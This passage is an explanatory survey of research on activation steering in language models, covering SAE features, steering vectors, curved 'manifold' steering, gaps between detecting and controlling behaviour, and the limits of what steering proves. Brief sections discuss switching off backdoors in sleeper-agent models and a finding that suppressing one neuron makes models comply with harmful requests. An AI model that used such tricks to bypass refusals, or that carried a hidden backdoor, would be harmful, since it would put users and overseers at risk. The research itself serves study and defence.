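The best-known steering demonstration used an SAE feature. Anthropic's researchers had trained SAEs on their model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 the company briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which this feature stayed far above its normal strength. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and could claim to be the bridge. Ronge and colleagues describe one of the less famous examples from the same research, in which the researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal value and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally recommended walking, but with this change it recommended walking across the bridge.

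This demonstration was good evidence that features found without labels in a commercial model can have strong, recognisable effects, but it didn't measure how reliably features can control a model. The researchers had picked one feature from millions, and its effect was very easy to spot. Nobody had specified when the model should mention the bridge, so a mention in a recipe or a love story counted as a success. A developer who wanted a model to be more honest or more cautious would need its behaviour to change only in the right situations.

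Ronge and colleagues tried the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. Some features worked as their labels suggested. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but when the researchers turned up a feature labelled as mentions of coffee, it wrote about black coffee instead. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness made it continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. The coffee feature needed a strength of 2 and the sadness feature needed 10, so a strength that works for one feature may not work for another. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers had little effect.

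Other labels were misleading. One feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff" and therefore also on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on the exposure setting of a camera, and turning it down suppressed that meaning too. In both cases, the effects of steering matched what activated the feature rather than its label, so a developer who relied on the label would have changed the model's behaviour in places they had no reason to check.

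Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples by hand, and say they lacked the resources for a representative test. We therefore can't tell from their results how common such features are. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find.

### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues calculated steerability separately for each test question, and it varied widely within every trait. For some traits, most questions moved in the intended direction, though by different amounts. For others, the questions formed two clusters, one of which moved the wrong way. Several vectors pushed almost half of the questions in the wrong direction, even when their average effect was positive.

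The answer format caused part of the problem. The researchers had shuffled the answers so that "A" and "B" each showed the trait equally often, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other. Steering worked better when the right letter was "B" on one set of questions about corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction), and when it was "A" on a set about whether the model knows what it is. A vector that only made "A" more likely would push the model the right way on half of the questions and the wrong way on the other half, so a letter preference can produce many failures. But for many traits, most of the variation remained after the researchers accounted for the letters and for a similar preference between "Yes" and "No".

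How well steering worked depended more on the trait than on the model. Traits that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77), although the two models differ in size, design and training data.

Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Sometimes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asked for one thing and the user asked for the opposite. Vectors built on the original prompts usually still worked if they had worked before, but their effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for developers, who often want to steer a model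 because it doesn't already behave the way they want.

Braun repeated the experiment with 36 of these traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering moved *m* the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The share was 3% for the best trait and 50% for the worst. A question counts whenever *m* falls, even if the model still gives the same answer, so these shares are not error rates. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a steered model would go wrong in a long reply.

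The thesis then covers what predicts these failures. For each pair of training examples, let Δᵢ be the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector *v* is the average of the Δᵢ. It summarizes them well if they point in similar directions; otherwise, much of each one cancels out.

Suppose there are only two pairs and two dimensions. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with this average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they average to (1, 0), and the similarity is only 0.32. In the second case *v* is much shorter than either difference and describes neither of them well. Braun found the same pattern in the model. The individual differences were about twice as long as *v* for the traits that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.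 The differences had similar lengths across traits, so *v* was relatively short for the hardest traits mainly because their differences pointed in less consistent directions.

Traits whose differences agreed more in direction were significantly easier to steer, and fewer of their questions moved the wrong way. So were traits for which the two groups of activations were further apart along *v*, which Braun measures with

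*d*′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances here are of the two groups' readings along *v*. A researcher can calculate both measures from the training activations before steering, which makes them useful as a warning. The results come from one small model and one family of questions, and Braun notes that they are correlations, which do not prove what causes steering to fail.

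Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples of the trait. The resulting vectors differed widely, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none of the seven kinds was clearly best. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues had earlier reported the same pattern in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Traits that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others, and Braun concludes that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the trait.

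The results for individual questions complicate this conclusion. Different vectors did not necessarily move the same questions the right way, and for some pairs the correlation across questions was negative. The training prompt therefore seems to affect which questions fail, even if it has little influence on how many do.

Some behaviours depend largely on a single direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this is true of refusal in chat models. When no single direction works for a trait, Tan and colleagues suggest, researchers may be treating several of the model's behaviours as one trait, or the model may not represent the trait linearly.

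### Steering along a curve

The days of the week are a clear example of a nonlinear representation. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, studied this example in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each day, they averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with that answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, as earlier studies had found.

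A straight line between two points on a loop passes inside the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, well away from every day. Questions about days don't normally produce activations there, so the later layers haven't been specifically trained to treat such a point as Tuesday or Wednesday, and their output may be hard to predict.

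Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared two ways of moving from one day to another:

- Straight: *h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t h*₁
- Curved: *h*(*t*) = *g*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t u*₁)

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the average activations for the first and last day, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are their positions along the curve, and *g* maps a position to an activation. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, both paths go from the first day to the last.

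The researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along every path and recorded the probability of each day. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account for general readers, includes an interactive version of this comparison.

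They ran the same test with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. To measure how unusual the steered outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives without steering, and added up each path's distance from that curve. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They started from a path along the curve of ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve as a target. Then they scored how closely the activations they found followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

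| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs: curved path | Distance from ordinary outputs: straight path | Match with activation curve: path found from outputs | Match with activation curve: straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse experiment is the stronger evidence that the curve matters to the model's output, rather than only describing its activations. However, the search was limited to the 32 dimensions in which the activations vary most, which may have helped it stay near the curve, and the match for ages was only moderate.

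The method also worked in two dimensions. In one task, the model had to learn an arbitrary grid of words from a prompt that listed them in the order a random walk visited them. The researchers fitted a curved surface to the activations and could then move the model's predictions along a row with little change to the column, or vice versa. In a small video model of a car in a valley, following the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following the straight path made the car blur and then jump to its final position.

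These results show more about what happens between two settings than about whether a model can reach the second one. Both paths end at essentially the same activation, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" can set the activation directly to the average for Thursday. The curve is useful for reaching intermediate values. It may also help explain why ordinary steering behaves erratically as its strength increases, because the researcher is moving along a straight line without knowing where the model's usual activations lie.

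Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the faults of linear steering, including its brittleness and side effects, come from assuming the wrong geometry. Their experiments support this for concepts with a known order and single-token answers. They have not tested refusal or sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and nobody knows in advance what shape such a trait should have. They report paths averaged over 16 prompts per task, so their figures can't be compared with the share of questions on which Tan and colleagues saw steering move answers the wrong way.

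In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) look for structure in a model's activations over a whole answer. They train a small network to compress the activations up to a given token into 128 numbers, chosen so that the current numbers predict the next ones. When one of OpenAI's open models solved mathematics problems, these numbers fell into groups that matched recognisable phases of work, such as setting up the problem or checking a candidate answer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that steering a model towards or away from particular states changed how it searched for a solution.

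Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives a more general formula:

*h*′ = *f*⁻¹(*f*(*h*) + α*e*)

The function *f* is an invertible neural network that maps the activation to new coordinates, *e* selects the coordinate to change, and *f*⁻¹ maps the result back. If *f* is a rotation, this is the same as adding an ordinary steering vector. In Kim's only experiment, on refusal, the nonlinear method had about as much effect as linear steering but changed the activations far less.

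Kim trains the map *f* to make the intervention work, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues fit Goodfire's curve to activations from ordinary inputs before they steer. Training for the effect can be an advantage if a developer wants only the effect. But it weakens the case that *f* has found something the model already used, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can appear to find a variable even in an untrained network. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting to natural activations helps rule out such false matches.

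## Whether a direction that detects a behaviour can also change it

Researchers often build a steering vector and a detector from the same two sets of examples, one with some property and one without it. A direction can separate the two sets well and still not change the model's behaviour when it is added to the activations. We can see why in a network whose activation has only two numbers.

Suppose the network should decline questions about invented names and answer questions about real ones. Let *p* be 1 for an invented name and −1 for a real one. The early layers write *p* into both numbers:

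*h* = (*p*, *p*)

The last layer makes the network decline if the second number is positive, and doesn't use the first. A probe on the first number always predicts correctly whether the network will decline. But if we take a question about a real name and add 10 to the first number, *h* goes from (−1, −1) to (9, −1), and the network still answers. Adding 2 to the second number instead would have made it decline.

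The probe correctly shows that this network represents whether a name is invented. The network also uses that information, but it stores two copies, and the probe found the one that the last layer does not use.

A trained probe may well give more weight to that copy. Suppose the first number varies around *p* with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference in means by the variance, so it gives the first number 100 times the weight of the second. The probe is still almost perfect, although the network now responds wrongly to about one name in six. The difference in means is (2, 2), and adding that vector would change the output. So two vectors built from the same examples can differ in whether they steer the network at all.

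### Echo vectors

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) introduced the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for steering it. They list four earlier studies that found such a discrepancy. They write that it is not surprising in itself, because a probe can pick up redundant or incidental correlations, but they also suggest a reason why transformers might be especially prone to it.

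Imagine an attention layer that does nothing but copy information to each token from the one immediately before:

*t*ᵢ′ = *t*ᵢ + *A t*ᵢ₋₁

Here *t*ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*, and *A* is a matrix that rotates the copied vector so that information about the previous token stays separate from information about the current one. If *v* represented toxic content before this layer, then after it *v* means the current token is toxic and *Av* means the previous one was. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo vectors. An SAE trained on the layer's output would probably have a separate feature for each.

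Now suppose a researcher trains a toxicity probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. Any toxic content came earlier, so the probe finds *Av*. The researcher subtracts *Av* at every token to make the model's text less toxic. But the next word may depend more on whether the current token is toxic, and the best intervention would then look more like this:

*t* − c₁*v* − c₂*Av*

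The researcher has to find c₁ and c₂ by experiment, because the probe does not supply them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this analysis as speculative, and it rests on an idealised layer. If real networks contain echo vectors, a developer who picks a toxicity feature from an SAE dictionary may pick a copy that has little influence on the output.

### Code fences and invented names

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared detection with control in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues had steered the same model to decline questions about unknown names.

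The researchers started with a behaviour that one direction can both detect and change. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always put a markdown code fence around its answer, so the answer began with three backticks instead of an opening brace. The model's output matrix contains one vector for each token. The researchers subtracted the vector for the backticks from the vector for the brace, and readings along the resulting direction separated fenced answers from unfenced ones. Adding the same direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence on 100% of queries, and every answer was still valid JSON and correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The change was abrupt, with fences on all the answers at strengths below 2.5 and on none above 3.5.

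This is about as precise as steering gets, but an instruction in the prompt also removed the fence every time. The direction also acts very close to the output, where it raises one token's score relative to another's, so we can learn little from its success about how the rest of the network represents formats.

For the other behaviour, the researchers used 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented name scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a linear probe reached 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, so every invented name scored above every real one.

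Some of this signal may come from spelling. The length of the name's input vector, which exists before the network has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents how familiar a name is.

Even so, the model made up answers for about 70% of the invented names. The researchers tried several ways of using the detectors to reduce this.

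| Intervention | How well it detects invented names | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference in means | AUC 1.000 | More fabrication |
| Add a direction built from cautious opening words | AUC about 1 | Fabrication fell from about 70% to about 40% |
| Amplify an SAE feature up to 50 times | Active on 88% of invented names and no real ones | No change in refusals |
| Switch off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate the names | One neuron in this layer has 88% accuracy | No change |

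The direction in the second row is the average output-matrix vector of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The researchers built a refusal direction the same way, from "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine between this detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine between the difference in means and the refusal direction was −0.06. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02.

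Galeone and colleagues trace the failure to how the model produces its first word. At layer 25, the logit lens showed that the model was about to repeat a fragment of the name, "Nor" for Norlandia, with a probability of about 99%. The part of the activation outside the detection direction was around 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it barely changed the prediction. But this ratio was even higher for real names, so it cannot by itself explain why the model makes things up about invented ones.

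Another possible reason the difference in means increased fabrication is that the model made up answers to most of the questions about invented names. The average activation on those questions therefore came mostly from cases where the model was about to fabricate, so a vector built from that average may push it towards fabrication.

Ferrando and colleagues found an SAE feature for unknown names that did cause refusals in the same model. Their feature came from the middle of the network, while the SAE feature that failed here was in layer 22 of 26, which leaves few later layers for it to affect. This failure does not show that detectors of invented names in general cannot steer the model.

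### Rotating the detector

The researchers then tried mixing the detection direction with the refusal direction:

*d*(θ) = cos θ · *d*_detect + sin θ · *d*_⊥

Here *d*_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to *d*_detect, scaled to unit length. At 15 degrees, the mixture contains 0.97 of the detection direction and 0.26 of *d*_⊥. They tested the mixture on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Without steering | With the 15-degree direction |
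|---|---|---|
| 30 about obviously invented names | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| 30 about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| 25 easy real questions | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure real questions | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 about real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

This is a large improvement, and the steering caused only one false refusal in 55 real questions. But it is weaker evidence that the rotation was responsible, because the test compared the mixture only with no steering. The researchers had chosen the angle in a smaller trial with 20 invented names. In that trial, the model declined 85% of the questions with the pure detection direction, 90% at 15 degrees and 80% with *d*_⊥ alone. The difference between 85% and 90% is a single name, and Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the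 trial was too small to single out an angle. "Failed control" fairly describes the difference in means and the SAE feature, but the direction built from cautious words worked reasonably well without any rotation.

### What the angle means

The cosine between the detection and refusal directions stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, barely changed the cosine in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.1197 to 0.1200. Galeone and colleagues see this relationship as a stable property that models acquire in pretraining.

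The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the contrasted side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the word vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give

cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

Real word vectors are not all at right angles, so the calculation doesn't establish where 0.12 comes from. But the researchers used the same lists for every model, so we should expect similar cosines even if the two directions have nothing else in common.

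Although the angles were similar in the two models, Llama declined every question about an invented name in the researchers' small test set, while Gemma usually made up an answer. Some information about whether a name is real must therefore affect Llama's refusals by a route that these two directions do not capture.

Galeone's group rejected the idea that a developer could predict whether a detector will steer by measuring its angle to the direction that changes the behaviour. For format, the cosine was 1 only because the researchers used the same vector to detect and to steer. When they built a fence detector from activations, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that removes the fence, just as with invented names. There is also no single detection direction to measure from, since their two detectors of invented names both had an AUC of about 1 but a cosine of only 0.11 with each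 other.

The two behaviours did differ in how well the direction that controls each one also detects it. The format direction separated fenced from clean answers with an AUC of about 1, while the refusal direction separated invented from real names with an AUC of only about 0.7. This comparison requires a direction already known to steer the model, so it cannot replace a steering experiment.

All this evidence comes from two behaviours and models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most conditions had between 20 and 55 questions, and the researchers picked the words for the directions by hand. The intervention that worked on the smaller Gemma model did not work on the larger one.

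### Backdoors and grid worlds

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues took the six questions that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used for their sleeper-agent detector, built directions from them for 16 other models with backdoors, and tried to switch the backdoors off by steering. The directions did no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Because the two studies used different models, they don't show that detection can succeed and steering fail in the same network.

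Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested both detecting and changing a behaviour in one model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small text grid, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. A nonlinear readout used the activations at the last 12 or so tokens of reasoning to predict how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one of the four moves. On held-out data, its predictions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning and 0.371 for one that used position.

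The researchers then tried to change the move by editing the activations at the same tokens.

| Intervention | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Copy a low-dimensional part of the activations from another decision | 0% |
| Copy all the activations at these tokens from another decision | 20.8% |

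Editing the text was far more effective. The researchers added one sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if its probability for the move it would eventually have made was below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 95% or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

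Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the activations are causally irrelevant. They tried only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and they had no direction already known to steer this model with which to check that their method could work. Another limitation is that the readout predicted how decided the model was, while the interventions tried to change which move it made. A model can be equally decided about going left and going right, so a readout can predict decisiveness accurately without containing information about which move the model will choose. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a detection-control gap than one might infer from the figures 0.771 and 3.6%.

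In the grid experiment, probes tested on states outside their training set could tell with 100% accuracy whether the model was carrying the key, and could identify its exact position with 34.8% accuracy, before the model reasoned. After it reasoned, these figures fell to 89.5% and 13.1%, yet its moves agreed better with the position that the probes read and with the preferences that the researchers had inferred from its earlier choices.

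### What a model says about risk and what it does

A developer can also try to detect a model's behaviour by giving the model a questionnaire, which takes little effort. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same steering vector changes both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour.

They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games that psychologists use to study risk. The player turns over cards in one and pumps up a balloon in the other, and each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one that asks directly about risky activities. They calculated all the outcomes from the probabilities of answer tokens, without sampling full replies.

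The vectors came from four kinds of source. The researchers compared each vector's effect with the effects of random directions, and counted it only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from their average in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on the games | Median effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 on risk, 6.9 on personality |
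| Descriptions of a person who takes risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 game tests. They made a model describe itself as more of a risk-taker without making it take more risks. Stronger steering didn't change this. Vectors built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 game tests, but their effect on the questionnaires was weak and inconsistent.

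Instruction vectors affected both, so they seemed to be an exception, but a vector built from "Flip as many cards as possible" may simply make larger numbers more likely. Kocielnik and colleagues report on their project page that after they removed twelve directions for features such as wording and quantity, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the games, compared with 74% for vectors built from the model's own choices.

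The directions that changed the model's behaviour in the games were nearly at right angles to those that changed its questionnaire answers, and each kind kept almost all of its effect when the researchers removed the other. When they added one of each, behaviour and answers shifted together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of one, the answers and behaviour showed opposite levels of risk in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who checks a steering vector with a questionnaire could approve one that has no effect on the model's actions, or the opposite effect.

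Even the vectors that changed behaviour gave only narrow control. A vector built from choices in either the card game or the balloon game kept about 7% of its effect in the other. These vectors seem to control how many cards the model turns over or how often it pumps the balloon, and none of the nine methods produced a vector for risk-taking in general.

### Neurons that detect and steer

Some components can both detect a behaviour and change it. Kazemi and colleagues (2026), cited by Galeone and colleagues, found single neurons that detect harmful prompts almost perfectly in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. Suppressing one such neuron was enough to make the model comply with harmful requests.

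Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons more broadly, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. An MLP neuron contributes

*a*(*h*) · *w*

to the residual stream. The activation *a*(*h*) is a number that depends on the context, and *w* is a fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They chose neurons by looking at what activates them and at what they contribute to the output, without training a classifier or a dictionary. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

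A neuron can detect with one direction and steer with another. It detects through *a*(*h*) and steers through *w*, and the two can be unrelated. In the two-number example, a neuron could take its activation from the first number and write its output to the second. It would detect invented names and cause refusals, even though the direction it reads is at right angles to the direction it writes.

The texts that activate a neuron can also be a poor guide to how it affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. They also found that a neuron contributes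 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This may help explain why *w* makes a usable steering vector.

### Steering a robot along its detector

The clearest success for a detector's own direction comes from robots. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and produce movements for a robot. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, borrow two definitions from control engineering:

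- A feature of the robot's behaviour is *observable* at a layer if a single function can recover it from the activations for every input.
- It is *controllable* to a target range if a single function can change the activations so that the behaviour falls in that range for every input.

They note that these are independent properties, but they use the first to pursue the second. A linear probe, which they call an observer, gives a reading *s* = *w·h* + *b*, where *h* is the average activation over all tokens. If *s* is outside the target range, they add

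*u* = (*s*_target − *s*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

to every token, where *s*_target is the nearest edge of the range. This is the smallest change that moves the reading into the range. If the reading is already there, they change nothing, so the intervention is stronger for some inputs than for others. As with any steering along a probe's own direction, the formula guarantees the new reading but not the robot's behaviour, so they tested the behaviour separately.

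Most of these tests used a physical robot, with 50 attempts for each method. The wine bottle test used 100 attempts in simulation. "Value vectors" is an earlier method that steers the model with vectors from its MLP layers.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified model | Prompting | Value vectors | Observer's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
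| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The observer's direction did best in every test. The robot still picked up the mug every time, and the intervention added only about 1% to the computing time. The result meets more of the requirements for reliable control than most steering results, since the researchers specified the behaviour in advance and compared their method with prompting. But a quarter of the mug attempts ended with the wrong grasp, and the main baselines did not include random directions. In another test, the researchers limited how high the robot could lift an object. Clipping its movement commands worked well there, so changing the model's internal activity was not the only way to get the behaviour.

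### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in their models, layers and behaviours, so any explanation is tentative, but the labels used to derive each vector may matter. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the observers for these tasks on what the robot went on to do, and the vectors that changed risk-taking came from the model's own choices. The vectors that failed in Galeone's and Kocielnik's experiments came from labels for the input, such as whether a name was invented, or from descriptions of a personality. If a model's behaviour doesn't follow the labelled property, there is no particular reason to expect a good detector of that property to control the behaviour.

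This would also explain why refusal is so easy to steer. The usual labels for refusal, harmful and harmless, also describe the input, but chat models decline most harmful prompts, so these labels also separate refusals from answers. Gemma mostly fabricated answers about invented names, so the labels for the names matched refusals poorly.

Kocielnik and colleagues come closest to a direct test of this idea, because they varied the source of the vector while keeping the models and tasks the same. Other results are exceptions, though. Ferrando and colleagues chose their feature because it separated known from unknown names, rather than refusals from answers, and it still caused refusals. In the grid world, a direction associated with a move did not produce that move.

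A more direct explanation is that a direction steers only if later parts of the network respond to it in the relevant context. In May 2026, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic described two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Similar texts activated them, and both made words for "green" more likely. Turning down the first changed the answer to "Red", but turning down the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, turning this feature down changed the answer to the code for blue.

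They then tested whether these connections help predict which feature will work. They collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and guessing would score about 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355, but the predictions were still far from reliable.

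Later layers can also respond differently to the same vector at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. A developer who knows that a direction changes the right behaviour at one strength still has to test it at the strength they plan to use, and together with any other vectors they plan to add.

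## What successful steering proves about a network's representations

Suppose a vector passes those tests, and adding it reliably makes a model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this doesn't show the vector is how the model represents politeness, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect.

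### The null-space argument

Their argument relies on the Jacobian, a matrix *J* that records how sensitive the model's output is to changes in an activation. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that number increases. If the steering strength α is small,

change in logits ≈ α*Jv*

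The null space of *J* is the set of all vectors *u* for which *Ju* = 0. To a first approximation, adding one of these to the activation changes none of the logits, so adding it to a steering vector makes no difference to the vector's effect:

*J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv* + *Ju* = *Jv*

If the null space contains any vector besides zero, it also contains every multiple of that vector. Infinitely many steering vectors then have the same effect, so we can't tell from the effect which of them the network uses. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data are not enough to determine its value.

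The simplest case is an experiment that measures a single score, such as how much the model favours declining over answering. The Jacobian then has only one row, the gradient *g*, and

*s*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *s*(*h*) + α *g·v*

In Gemma 2 2B, *v* has 2,304 numbers, but the experiment measures only *g·v*. This determines the component of *v* along *g* but not its components in the 2,303 directions perpendicular to *g*.

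The free part can be large. In a network with three numbers and *g* = (2, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0) both raise the score by 2α, although the angle between them is 143 degrees. This is another reason not to infer much from the cosine of 0.12 between Galeone and colleagues' detection and refusal directions, because a different vector with the same effect could have given a different cosine.

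### How much freedom remains

Two vectors with the same effect on one score may differ in their other effects. Each additional effect we require can narrow the set of vectors that qualify.

| What has to match, to first order | Free dimensions out of 2,304 |
|---|---|
| One score on one prompt | 2,303 |
| The average of one score over many prompts | 2,303 |
| One score on each of 1,000 prompts | At least 1,304 |
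| Every logit on one prompt | 2,304 minus the rank of *J* |
| Every logit on every prompt | Only what all the prompts' null spaces have in common, which may be nothing |

The rank of *J* is the number of independent directions that affect the output. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so *J* has over 100 times as many rows as columns. A matrix of that shape need not have any nonzero vectors in its null space.

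The proof also has a gap when there is more than one prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if the outputs match on every prompt and at every strength. But the Jacobian *J* depends on the prompt, and the proof treats its null space as the same for all prompts. A vector that leaves the output unchanged on one prompt may change it on another. The proof therefore shows that each prompt has its own set of equivalent vectors, provided that *J* has less than full rank there, but not that some pair of vectors is equivalent on every prompt.

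A steering vector's average effect on a score depends only on the average gradient across prompts. Most steering experiments report averages, so their results put very little constraint on the vector. Two vectors can raise the average score equally while shifting the scores of individual prompts in different directions, much as Braun found for vectors built from different training prompts.

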